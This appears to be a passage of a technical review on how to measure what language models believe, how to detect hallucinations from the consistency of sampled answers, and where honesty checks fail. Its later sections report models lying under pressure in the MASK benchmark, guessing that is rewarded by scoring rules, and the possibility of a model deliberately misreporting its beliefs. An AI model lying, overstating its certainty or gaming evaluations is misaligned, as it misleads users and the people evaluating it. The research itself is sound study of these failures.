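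For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads with probability 0.678 before training and 0.041 after. Arabi and colleagues found that, on types of distribution not included in the training, training removed 36% of the error beyond what chance variation would cause, while using the best temperature for each target removed only 19%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

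In a second experiment, they trained the model on draws from urns and on opinion survey results. The training removed 56% to 69% of the error even when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from a respondent's country. The model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points.

The mismatch between stated and sampled probabilities therefore comes at least partly from training, and developers could reduce it. But the researchers chose the target distributions, and they did not test whether a model that is 60% sure of a date would, after this training, give that date in 60% of its samples. Wagner and Abend's argument implies that most users would not want it to.

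### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model's samples and stated probabilities disagree, one way to decide between them is to check which better predicts what the model does next. This follows interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

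They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among ranges or degrees of likelihood, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of those 13 specified a probability threshold, how bad each kind of mistake would be, or the payoffs of a bet.

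The test assumes that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It has four steps:

1. On a set of training cases, estimate how each answer depends on z. The stated probability should vary around z itself. The chance of a "yes" follows logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.
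2. For a new case, infer z from some of the answers, such as the three about probability.
3. Use this z to predict the remaining answers.
4. Compare the predictions with what the model actually answered.

For the most capable of the nine models tested, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. They also worked for kinds of decision and whole domains left out of the training cases. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

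Smolin and Wilder then inferred z from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this kept over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance. If all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, for example, the stated probability alone would rank more than 86% correctly. A strong model's answer to one direct question can therefore predict its later choices nearly as well as its answers to all the other prompts. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of those answers.

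The same experiment shows why the share of samples that give a decision is a poor measure of belief. As models get stronger, their choices come closer to switching abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 0.30, follows the thresholds it is given, and has a β of 10. If it is told to screen patients whose chance is at least 20%, it answers "yes" in more than 99% of samples. If the threshold is one third, it answers "yes" in 18%. Its belief is 0.30 in both cases, and neither share is close to that.

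The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Samples that each contain fresh reasoning therefore mix several opinions, while samples that continue from the same reasoning reflect only one.

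Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A simple risk score based on age and blood pressure would also predict many screening decisions, and few people would say the score believes anything. The test also covers only questions with two possible states, each answered in a single reply. But it shows that one number accounts for a strong model's choices across differently worded tasks, which could not be shown by measuring how often the model gives any single answer when sampled.

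### Do stated probabilities contain everything the model acts on?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) sets two conditions for treating a stated probability as the belief behind a model's choices. The paper assumes only that the model has some consistent preferences and chooses roughly in line with them, without assuming any particular goals.

The first condition is that the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses. Suppose a model states 0.3 for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease more often in the group that turns out to have it. Its choices then contain information that its stated probability leaves out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The second condition is needed because a model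 that stated random numbers and chose at random would meet the first.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at two reasoning levels), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks with 200 cases each. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though often by a small margin. Using the decision along with the stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama.

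The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. The other six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, in which choices don't have to shift at every step.

The stated probabilities also broke the rules of probability. If one of a patient's attributes is unknown, the patient's chance of illness should equal the average of the chances for each possible value of that attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' answers were often far from this average, and models that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

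Meeting both conditions would not prove that a model holds the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues describe it as closer to failing to disprove that claim, and point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could meet both conditions while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

A single probability doesn't show how much a model will change its belief in response to new information. Suppose one person has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, both should now put the chance of heads at 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

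In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a belief's content as the current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a written record of 64 tosses or a summary of its counts. They then added tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal reasoner would give both versions a weight of 64. The models gave the record a weight of 20 to 53 and the summary a weight of 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question.

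These differences are large in practice. Suppose three models estimate the chance of heads at 0.50 and then see 16 new tosses with only four heads. If their beliefs have weights of 9, 64 and 151, their estimates should fall to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.48. A candidate set drawn before the new tosses would look the same for all three. A tester has to add evidence to the prompt and sample again to tell the beliefs apart.

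Larger models came no closer to the correct weight, but reasoning helped. When three of the models first wrote out the counts and added the new ones, they gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether the observations came as a summary or as the record. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

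Li and colleagues also found that sampled and stated beliefs can depend on different parts of a prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a record of 64 coin tosses, its probability of heads followed the share of heads in the record fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its stated estimate hardly followed the record, with a slope of 0.02. When a source in the prompt stated the probability of heads instead, the stated estimate followed that figure, but the continuation did not. In the largest model they ran themselves, the stated estimates and continuations agreed much better.

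### Which of these is the belief?

Suppose an assistant answers "1932" to the bridge question in every sample, but says this answer has a 60% chance of being right. It then declines a bet that would win one point if the year is right and lose three if it is wrong. Accepting the bet makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

If a belief is a share of the output distribution, the model is certain of 1932, and its stated probability and its refusal to bet are separate outputs that conflict with that belief. This definition gives an exact quantity for any question and doesn't depend on the model describing itself well, which small models often fail to do. It also suits base models, whose job is to reproduce how text continues. If the aim is to predict what users will see in reply to a given prompt, the output distribution is the right thing to estimate, whether or not we call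 it belief.

If a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour across prompts, the model's confidence in 1932 is about 0.60. Repeatedly answering 1932 is consistent with that belief, because 1932 is the best single answer for anyone who holds it. This definition explains the refusal to bet, which the other definition does not. But the result depends on which prompts the tester includes, and it may be unclear for a weak model whose answers are inconsistent.

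The second definition has better support as an account of what capable assistants take to be true. The output distribution is still useful evidence, but instruction and preference training can push it towards certainty without changing how the model bets or what probability it states.

The errors that can affect a candidate set depend on which definition we use. Under the first, they are the errors measured in earlier sections, such as answers that ten samples miss or wordings that a beam drops, and a better decoder reduces them. Under the second, even a perfect decoder could give the wrong belief. A thousand samples of "1932" would show that it is the model's leading answer, but we would have to ask a different question to learn whether the model gives it a 0.60 or 0.99 chance of being correct.

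Varying the prompt partly helps. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the survey questions between calls, the error of GPT-4o's pooled answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. For Qwen3 8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model described fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Answers pooled over different prompts don't estimate the output distribution for any single prompt, so pooling is an improvement only on the second definition.

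Under either definition, candidate sets can still provide the list of possible answers a tester needs before asking a model for probabilities on an open question. Sampling won't produce that list if the model gives the same answer every time, but beam search can, as it did in the *Santa Clause* example. The tester can then ask the model how likely each answer is, and offer it bets on the answers to see whether its choices fit the probabilities it gives.

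## Does agreement among a model's answers show that they are right?

People who sample several answers from a model often care less about what it believes than about whether its answers are true. They reason that a model will repeat the same answer if it has learned the fact, while made-up answers will vary from sample to sample. Error detectors based on this idea catch many mistakes but miss those that the model makes consistently.

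### Detectors that compare repeated answers

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to predict which answers are wrong, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to longer answers. Their detector has four steps:

1. Ask the question once at temperature 0.1 to get the answer to check, then sample ten more answers at temperature 1.
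2. Group the ten answers by meaning, using another language model for the implication test described earlier.
3. Calculate the semantic entropy, either from token probabilities or from the number of answers in each group.
4. Flag the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Entropy estimates from ten samples are too low on average, as an earlier section showed, but this matters less here because a detector only has to rank questions by how doubtful they are.

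Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from 2023 on five sets of questions. Entropy over meanings had an average AUROC of 0.79, so a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time. The other methods had lower averages: 0.69 for entropy over strings, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Counting the answers in each meaning group worked about as well as using token probabilities, so the method can also be used when those probabilities aren't available.

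Later results vary more. In the 2025 tests described earlier, Park and Cho got a similar AUROC on TriviaQA but a lower one on CoQA, and Vashurin and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed worse than the plain probability of the answer.

Some failures come from the grouping step. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the detector put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

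Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different topics. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then measured the entropy of the answers to each question and scored each claim by the average across its questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

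*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence of a model's passage against 20 new passages the model writes from the same prompt. In one of five variants, a language model judges whether each new passage supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If 14 passages support a date of birth and six don't, the score is 0.3. The other variants measure agreement through text similarity, automatically written quiz questions, word frequencies or a classifier that detects contradictions.

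The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected these errors considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did, although the probabilities were also informative.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects only "confabulations", which they define as wrong claims that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies in pursuit of a reward. They also say that the method does not guarantee factual answers.

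Two examples from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show the difference. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials, although there is only one. With only two distinct answers, the semantic entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, and a majority vote would be wrong however the answers split. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model miscounts because it processes the word as four tokens rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly.

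Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations, which vary across samples instead of repeating, must be a major category of error. Their evidence is that semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, even though the classifier can in principle detect other kinds of error too. This argument is weak because they trained the classifier on only 400 examples per question set, so it may have been a poor classifier.

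In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these repeated errors. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

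An invented example shows how this affects a detector. Out of 1,000 questions, a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, while a large model makes 60 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones. A detector that catches every inconsistent error and no self-consistent one catches 86% of the small model's errors but only 55% of the large model's. If both models always repeat their right answers, an answer that passes the check is right about 93% of the time for the small model and 95% for the large one. Agreement is therefore still good evidence that an answer is right, even though the detector misses a larger share of the large model's errors.

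Tan and colleagues then measured how well several detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
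| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. If all the samples for an error share one meaning, their entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because all of those detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though the definition doesn't guarantee that result.

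A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes answers agree more often than at temperature 1. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers at a single token. If 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all match, then by the 5% standard used earlier, the other answer could still have 18% of the probability at that temperature, which corresponds to 32% at temperature 1. Some of these errors would probably stop looking consistent if a tester used ancestral samples.

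Semantic entropy also can't show why a model is uncertain. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that a high value could come from missing knowledge, poor calibration, or a failure in how the model passes information between its internal parts.

### Are more probable answers more often right?

Zenn and Geiping studied a related question about the probability of a single output by comparing eight decoding methods. Four of them (low temperature, top-k, top-p and epsilon sampling) alter the probabilities at each token. Two search for the most probable output, one by beam search and the other by drawing many samples and keeping the most probable. The last two approximate the sharpened distribution over whole outputs.

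They name 14 models in their paper: eight from the Qwen3 series, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Olmo 3. The introduction also gives the total as 14, but the list of contributions gives it as 12. Half are base models and half had further training, and none has more than about eight billion parameters. The main results come from models answering without a separate reasoning trace, with a limit of 3,072 tokens.

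The six benchmarks cover mathematics (MATH500), difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), medicine (MedQA) and following formatting instructions (IFEval). Zenn and Geiping looked at the link between probability and correctness at four levels:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one benchmark | More probable answers were usually more often right |
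| Different settings of one decoder | Settings that raised probability lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it |
| Different decoders | No decoder reliably beat sampling at temperature 0.25 |
| Several answers to one question | On average no link, except on MATH500 |

For the first comparison, they sorted each benchmark's outputs into ten equal groups by probability and calculated each group's accuracy. On MATH500, accuracy rose almost linearly with log-probability. The link was weaker but usually positive on the other benchmarks, though base models were less accurate on IFEval when their outputs were more probable. Averaging within groups hides much of the variation between individual outputs. The correlation across individual outputs followed the same pattern but was less extreme.

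Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens made little difference to the rank correlations, which suggests that the link did not arise only because longer answers are less probable.

The first and last rows of the table are compatible because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose every answer to an easy question has a log-probability between −5 and −10 and 90% are right, while every answer to a hard question has one between −40 and −60 and 20% are right. Log-probability is then a good guide to which question's answers to trust, but among the answers to either question, the more probable ones may be no more likely to be right than the rest.

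Zenn and Geiping compared answers to the same question by drawing 32 samples at temperature 0.25. The correlation between a sample's probability and its correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others, and centred on zero. It tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right. A low temperature removes most of the improbable answers, so the correlation might be stronger among ancestral samples.

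These results are about the probability of one complete output, including its working, not the total probability of an answer, which a majority vote estimates. When Zenn and Geiping weighted each vote by the probability of its output, accuracy was often lower than with equal votes. The bridge example suggests a reason. Sampling already gives 1932 votes roughly in proportion to its total probability. Weighting each vote again, by 0.06 for a "1932" wording and 0.12 for the empty output, penalises 1932 for having many wordings.

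In the comparison between decoders, searching harder for probable outputs didn't reliably improve answers. The methods that sharpen whole outputs did find more probable ones, and on MATH500 these were often more accurate. On other benchmarks they often weren't, even when Zenn and Geiping picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. Beam search often did worse than the temperature baseline, but its results are weak evidence about outputs close to the mode, because it used at most three beams and length normalisation, and it returned long outputs of low total probability.

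The link between probability and correctness across questions was also stronger where models were more accurate. This limits how much a model can improve by training on its own most probable outputs. When Zenn and Geiping trained Qwen3 base models this way, the results were often better on MATH500 and mixed elsewhere.

### Calibration and rewarded guessing

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities suggest, so that 80% of the answers with a probability of 0.8 are right. A poorly calibrated model can still be useful for detecting errors. If it gives 0.99 to a group of answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.95 to another group that are right half the time, both probabilities are far too high, but the more accurate group still has the higher one.

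Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, studied the probabilities that 15 chat models gave to their chosen options on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. More accurate models had probabilities that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but they were no better calibrated.

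Kalai and colleagues explain that base models are usually calibrated because training rewards them for matching the probabilities of the text they learn from. If raising or lowering the probability of a whole group of outputs would improve the match, training should make that adjustment. Later training has other objectives. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model is well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning is less so.

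Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated base model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Its error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass, used earlier in this report to correct sampled entropy.

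They argue that these errors survive further training because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. If a model assigns a 60% probability to 1932, its expected score is 0.6 points for answering and zero for abstaining.

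Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include a confidence target t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains by answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is three points, so answering 1932 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

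Rewarding guesses can produce misleading agreement when one answer earns more reward on average than the others. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, no date has this advantage, so its guesses can stay varied and semantic entropy can detect them. In the previous section's example, however, reward training raised the first answer's share to 99%, although it was still right for only 60% of questions. All ten samples would then give the first answer for 90% of questions, and that answer would be wrong for 40% of them.

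### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Repeated errors do not always come from ignorance. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model can answer a question correctly, but gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a small change to the prompt. They call these cases CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". A case has to pass three checks:

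1. The model answers the plain question correctly six times out of six, once with greedy search and five times at temperature 0.5.
2. With extra text before the question, its greedy answer is wrong.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

One added text is a child's request for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test they only need to pass, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. They set the certainty threshold at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each.

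Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers to questions the model could answer were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Tuning models to follow instructions made them more confident in their wrong answers. With the child's request, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

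The confident errors were not random slips. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under the two added texts had an overlap of 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. (Overlap here means the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.)

A later paper, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts all errors by whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain:

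| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Natural prompts, including requests to be truthful, can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when it knows the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across three base models and four kinds of prompt, the models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions they knew, and to 7–14% of those they knew from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

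The model may not have known the answers to some of these questions well. A model that gives the right answer 52% of the probability and a single rival 48% has about a 5% chance of passing the test of six correct answers, because temperature 0.5 strengthens its preference. A small change of prompt could easily make it prefer the rival. The plain questions also came with three worked examples and the altered prompts with only one, which might explain some of the changes.

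Weak knowledge is a less convincing explanation for a wrong answer given with high certainty. Such answers made up 9–43% of the errors on known questions. For the base Mistral model, with certainty measured by token probability, multiplying the rates gives roughly 0.9% of the known TriviaQA questions and 3.6% of those from Natural Questions. A user would not see these errors often, but a consistency check would not flag them.

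To test whether the knowledge was still there, Simhi and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal activations towards a pattern typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of those on questions the models had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

The researchers scored each remedy by the share of high-certainty errors on known questions that it caught. Asking the model to reflect on its answer, or giving it other instructions, worked worst. Refusing to answer when samples disagreed or entropy was high worked better, and classifiers trained on internal activations did better still. A classifier trained on extra examples of these errors did best, beating the existing methods by 1–5%. The certainty-based methods were bound to do poorly, because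 the researchers had selected the test errors for high certainty. Still, the results show that a method with a good average score can fail on these cases.

### Why a better decoder does not help

Suppose a chatty introduction leads the bridge model to give 1934 a probability of 0.95 and 1932, the year the bridge actually opened, the remaining 0.05. The chance that ten ancestral samples all gave 1934 would be about 60%. A tester who knew the whole distribution would calculate a semantic entropy of 0.20 nats and correctly conclude that the model is nearly certain under this prompt. A wider beam, more samples or a correction for unseen answers could at best bring the estimate closer to 0.20 nats, which would not reveal that 1934 is wrong.

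The two definitions of belief from the previous section describe this failure differently. If a belief is a share of the output distribution, the introduction changed the model's belief to a false one. If a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour across many prompts, the model may still believe the answer is 1932 but fail to express it under this prompt. The activation experiment fits the second description somewhat better, because the right answer was easier to recover when the model had given it before. Under either definition, the candidate set accurately reflects what the model outputs for that prompt.

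A tester therefore has to look beyond that one distribution, and asking the question under several prompts should expose many of these errors. In Simhi and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under different prompts overlapped by 13–41% on average, so many errors were specific to one prompt. They did not test using several prompts as a remedy, and it would not reveal a misconception that the model repeats under every prompt. To find that, the tester needs a second model that doesn't share the misconception, or a source that isn't a model.

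## When do uncertainty-based checks misjudge a model's honesty?

A model is honest if its assertions match its beliefs, and accurate if its beliefs match the facts. If a bridge opened in 1932, a model that believes it opened in 1934 and says so is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes the correct date but says 1934 to please a user is dishonest.

The definition needs care when a belief is only partial. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if an agent gives several answers some probability, a question about the answer can mean different things. It could be about whether there is one answer the agent believes, how probable the agent finds each answer, or, for a number, what value it expects on average. The bridge model, which gives 1932 a probability of 60%, can honestly name 1932 as its best answer as long as it doesn't claim to be certain.

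### How the checks work

An uncertainty-based honesty check infers what a model believes from the spread of its answers. It has five steps:

1. Ask the question several times in a neutral way.
2. Group the answers by meaning to form a candidate set.
3. Decide whether the answers agree closely enough to count as a settled belief.
4. Ask again in a situation that rewards a false answer, and record what the model asserts.
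5. Report a lie if the assertion contradicts the settled belief.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a widely used check of this kind. Each of its 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public, concerns a checkable statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. People wrote "pressure prompts" that tempt a model to misstate the fact, for example by asking it to make up statistics or continue a draft that contains a falsehood. The model also answers the neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the statement is yes-or-no. A second language model, the judge, identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares these answers.

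If the neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief and never counts the case as a lie. It also keeps evasive replies to the pressure prompt separate from lies. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lie in at least one of ten runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
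| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate. By that score, Llama 3.2 1B is the most honest model Ren and colleagues tested, at 86.9%, although its answers matched its beliefs in only 13.9% of cases. In most of the other cases, it had no settled belief to contradict or gave no clear answer.

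This affects one of the paper's main findings, that models trained with more computing power are more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation between computing power and the honesty score was −0.60. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a settled belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative, so part of the original result came from small models that had fewer consistent beliefs.

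An uncertainty-based check can wrongly report a lie when the model said what it believed or had no settled belief. It can also pass a model that asserted something it did not believe.

### Beams that point to the wrong belief

Suppose a tester uses the beam of five from the bridge example as the candidate set and concludes that the model believes 1934. If the model then tells a user "1932", the check wrongly reports a lie, because the beam missed 1932, the model's most probable answer.

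The clearest sign of this error is that the candidate set omits the asserted answer and covers little of the probability mass (0.40 here). Another sign is that the inferred belief changes with the beam width.

Drawing ancestral samples and grouping them by meaning removes this bias. The samples can still mislead by chance, so the tester should also require strong agreement among them. Fewer than one in 10,000 sets of ten samples would contain nine or more answers of 1934. MASK avoids the problem with beam search because it repeats the question instead of searching for the most probable outputs.

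### Guesses that look like beliefs

A small or sharpened candidate set can hide a model's uncertainty. The table shows how often every neutral answer to the bridge question would be 1932, which would make the model look certain of its answer.

| Decoder | 3 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 100% | 100% |

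Once the check has accepted 1932 as a settled belief, it can misjudge the model's honesty in two ways. It reports a lie if the model answers 1934 to the pressure prompt, although the model would have given that answer 28% of the time without pressure. It also misses the overstatement if the model tells a user that it is certain of 1932, because that claim doesn't contradict the accepted belief.

By the 5% standard used earlier, if three sampled answers match, the model's probability of giving that answer could still be as low as 37%. With five matching answers, it could be as low as 55%. It takes 29 matching answers to rule out probabilities below 90%.

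A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random would give the same answer three times in a row in 25% of cases. Its next answer would contradict those three half the time, so the check would report a lie in 12.5% of cases. Two further questions would reduce this to about 3% if their answers were equally random.

The MASK results for very small models fit this pattern. When Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B had a settled belief and made a clear statement under pressure, the statement contradicted the belief 49% of the time for each model. On yes-or-no questions, we would expect this rate if the statements were unrelated to the beliefs, although a mixture of lies and honest answers could also produce it. The rate for Grok 2 was 82%, which is hard to explain by guessing because the model answered consistently and correctly for 72.5% of the statements when asked neutrally.

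Running the pressure prompt more often makes this problem worse. The ten-run column in the MASK table counts a case as a lie if any run contradicts the belief. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, with or without pressure. Its three neutral answers would all match the more common answer in 51% of cases, and in 89% of those cases, at least one of ten pressured answers would contradict it. Llama 3.2 1B's lie rate nearly tripled with ten runs, while Grok 2's rose by about an eighth. Some of the increase may come from occasional lying, but unstable answers would also produce an increase.

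A better approach is to sample many answers at temperature 1, with and without pressure, and compare how often each answer appears. If 1934 makes up 28% of neutral answers, a rise to 30% under pressure means the pressure changed little, while a rise to 95% means it changed a lot, whether or not the model had a settled belief to begin with. If training has made the model repeat its best guess every time, more samples won't help, and the tester also has to ask the model for a probability.

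### Varied answers from a model that knows

Answers can also vary when a model knows the facts. Suppose a model knows that a bridge opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1934. When asked when it opened, the model sometimes gives one year and sometimes the other. A check that requires sampled answers to agree records no belief, so it can't detect a lie if the model says 1950 under pressure. The same thing happens when a check mistakenly counts two wordings of one answer as different answers.

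Consistent answers to more specific versions of a question are a sign that the original was ambiguous. The tester can resolve the ambiguity by asking about trains and cars separately. Changing the decoder can't resolve it, because the split between the two years correctly reflects the model's output distribution for the original question.

Ambiguous questions can also lead to false accusations of lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. The dataset labels an answer as a lie if the model got the question right under neutral wording but wrong when the prompt suggested a harmful purpose. They had another model check the questions, and it flagged 20% as having the wrong official answer and 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers. Manual spot checks found a similar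 error rate.

In the transcripts, the checking model disagreed with the official answer for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The rate is probably higher for samples labelled lies because a model can switch between two defensible options without lying. Cooney and colleagues do not know how much this affected results based on the dataset.

Another remedy is to expect some variation in a model's answers instead of treating it as ignorance. Smolin and Wilder's test, described earlier, infers one hidden number from answers to 16 differently worded prompts. They found that seemingly contradictory answers from weaker models, such as a probability of 60% followed by a refusal to bet at favourable odds, can sometimes reflect the same hidden number on different scales. A rule that requires every answer to match would discard these cases.

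### Refusals and empty outputs

A careless check can count an empty output or a refusal as an answer, although neither supports any particular answer. On the bridge question, the semantic entropy is 0.92 nats if the empty output counts as a third answer alongside the two years, but 0.63 nats among outputs that name a year. A tester should report the 12% chance of an empty output because it is part of the model's behaviour, but should report it separately from the model's doubt about the year.

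Software faults can produce such outputs without the tester noticing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), a comparison of 14 models, found that a provider had cut off a third of one model's answers mid-sentence while reporting success. The automatic classifier scored the fragments as real answers, which put the model last. When the researchers read the fragments and scored them by what they supported, the model came sixth. Testers can avoid this error by checking that each output finished before grouping it.

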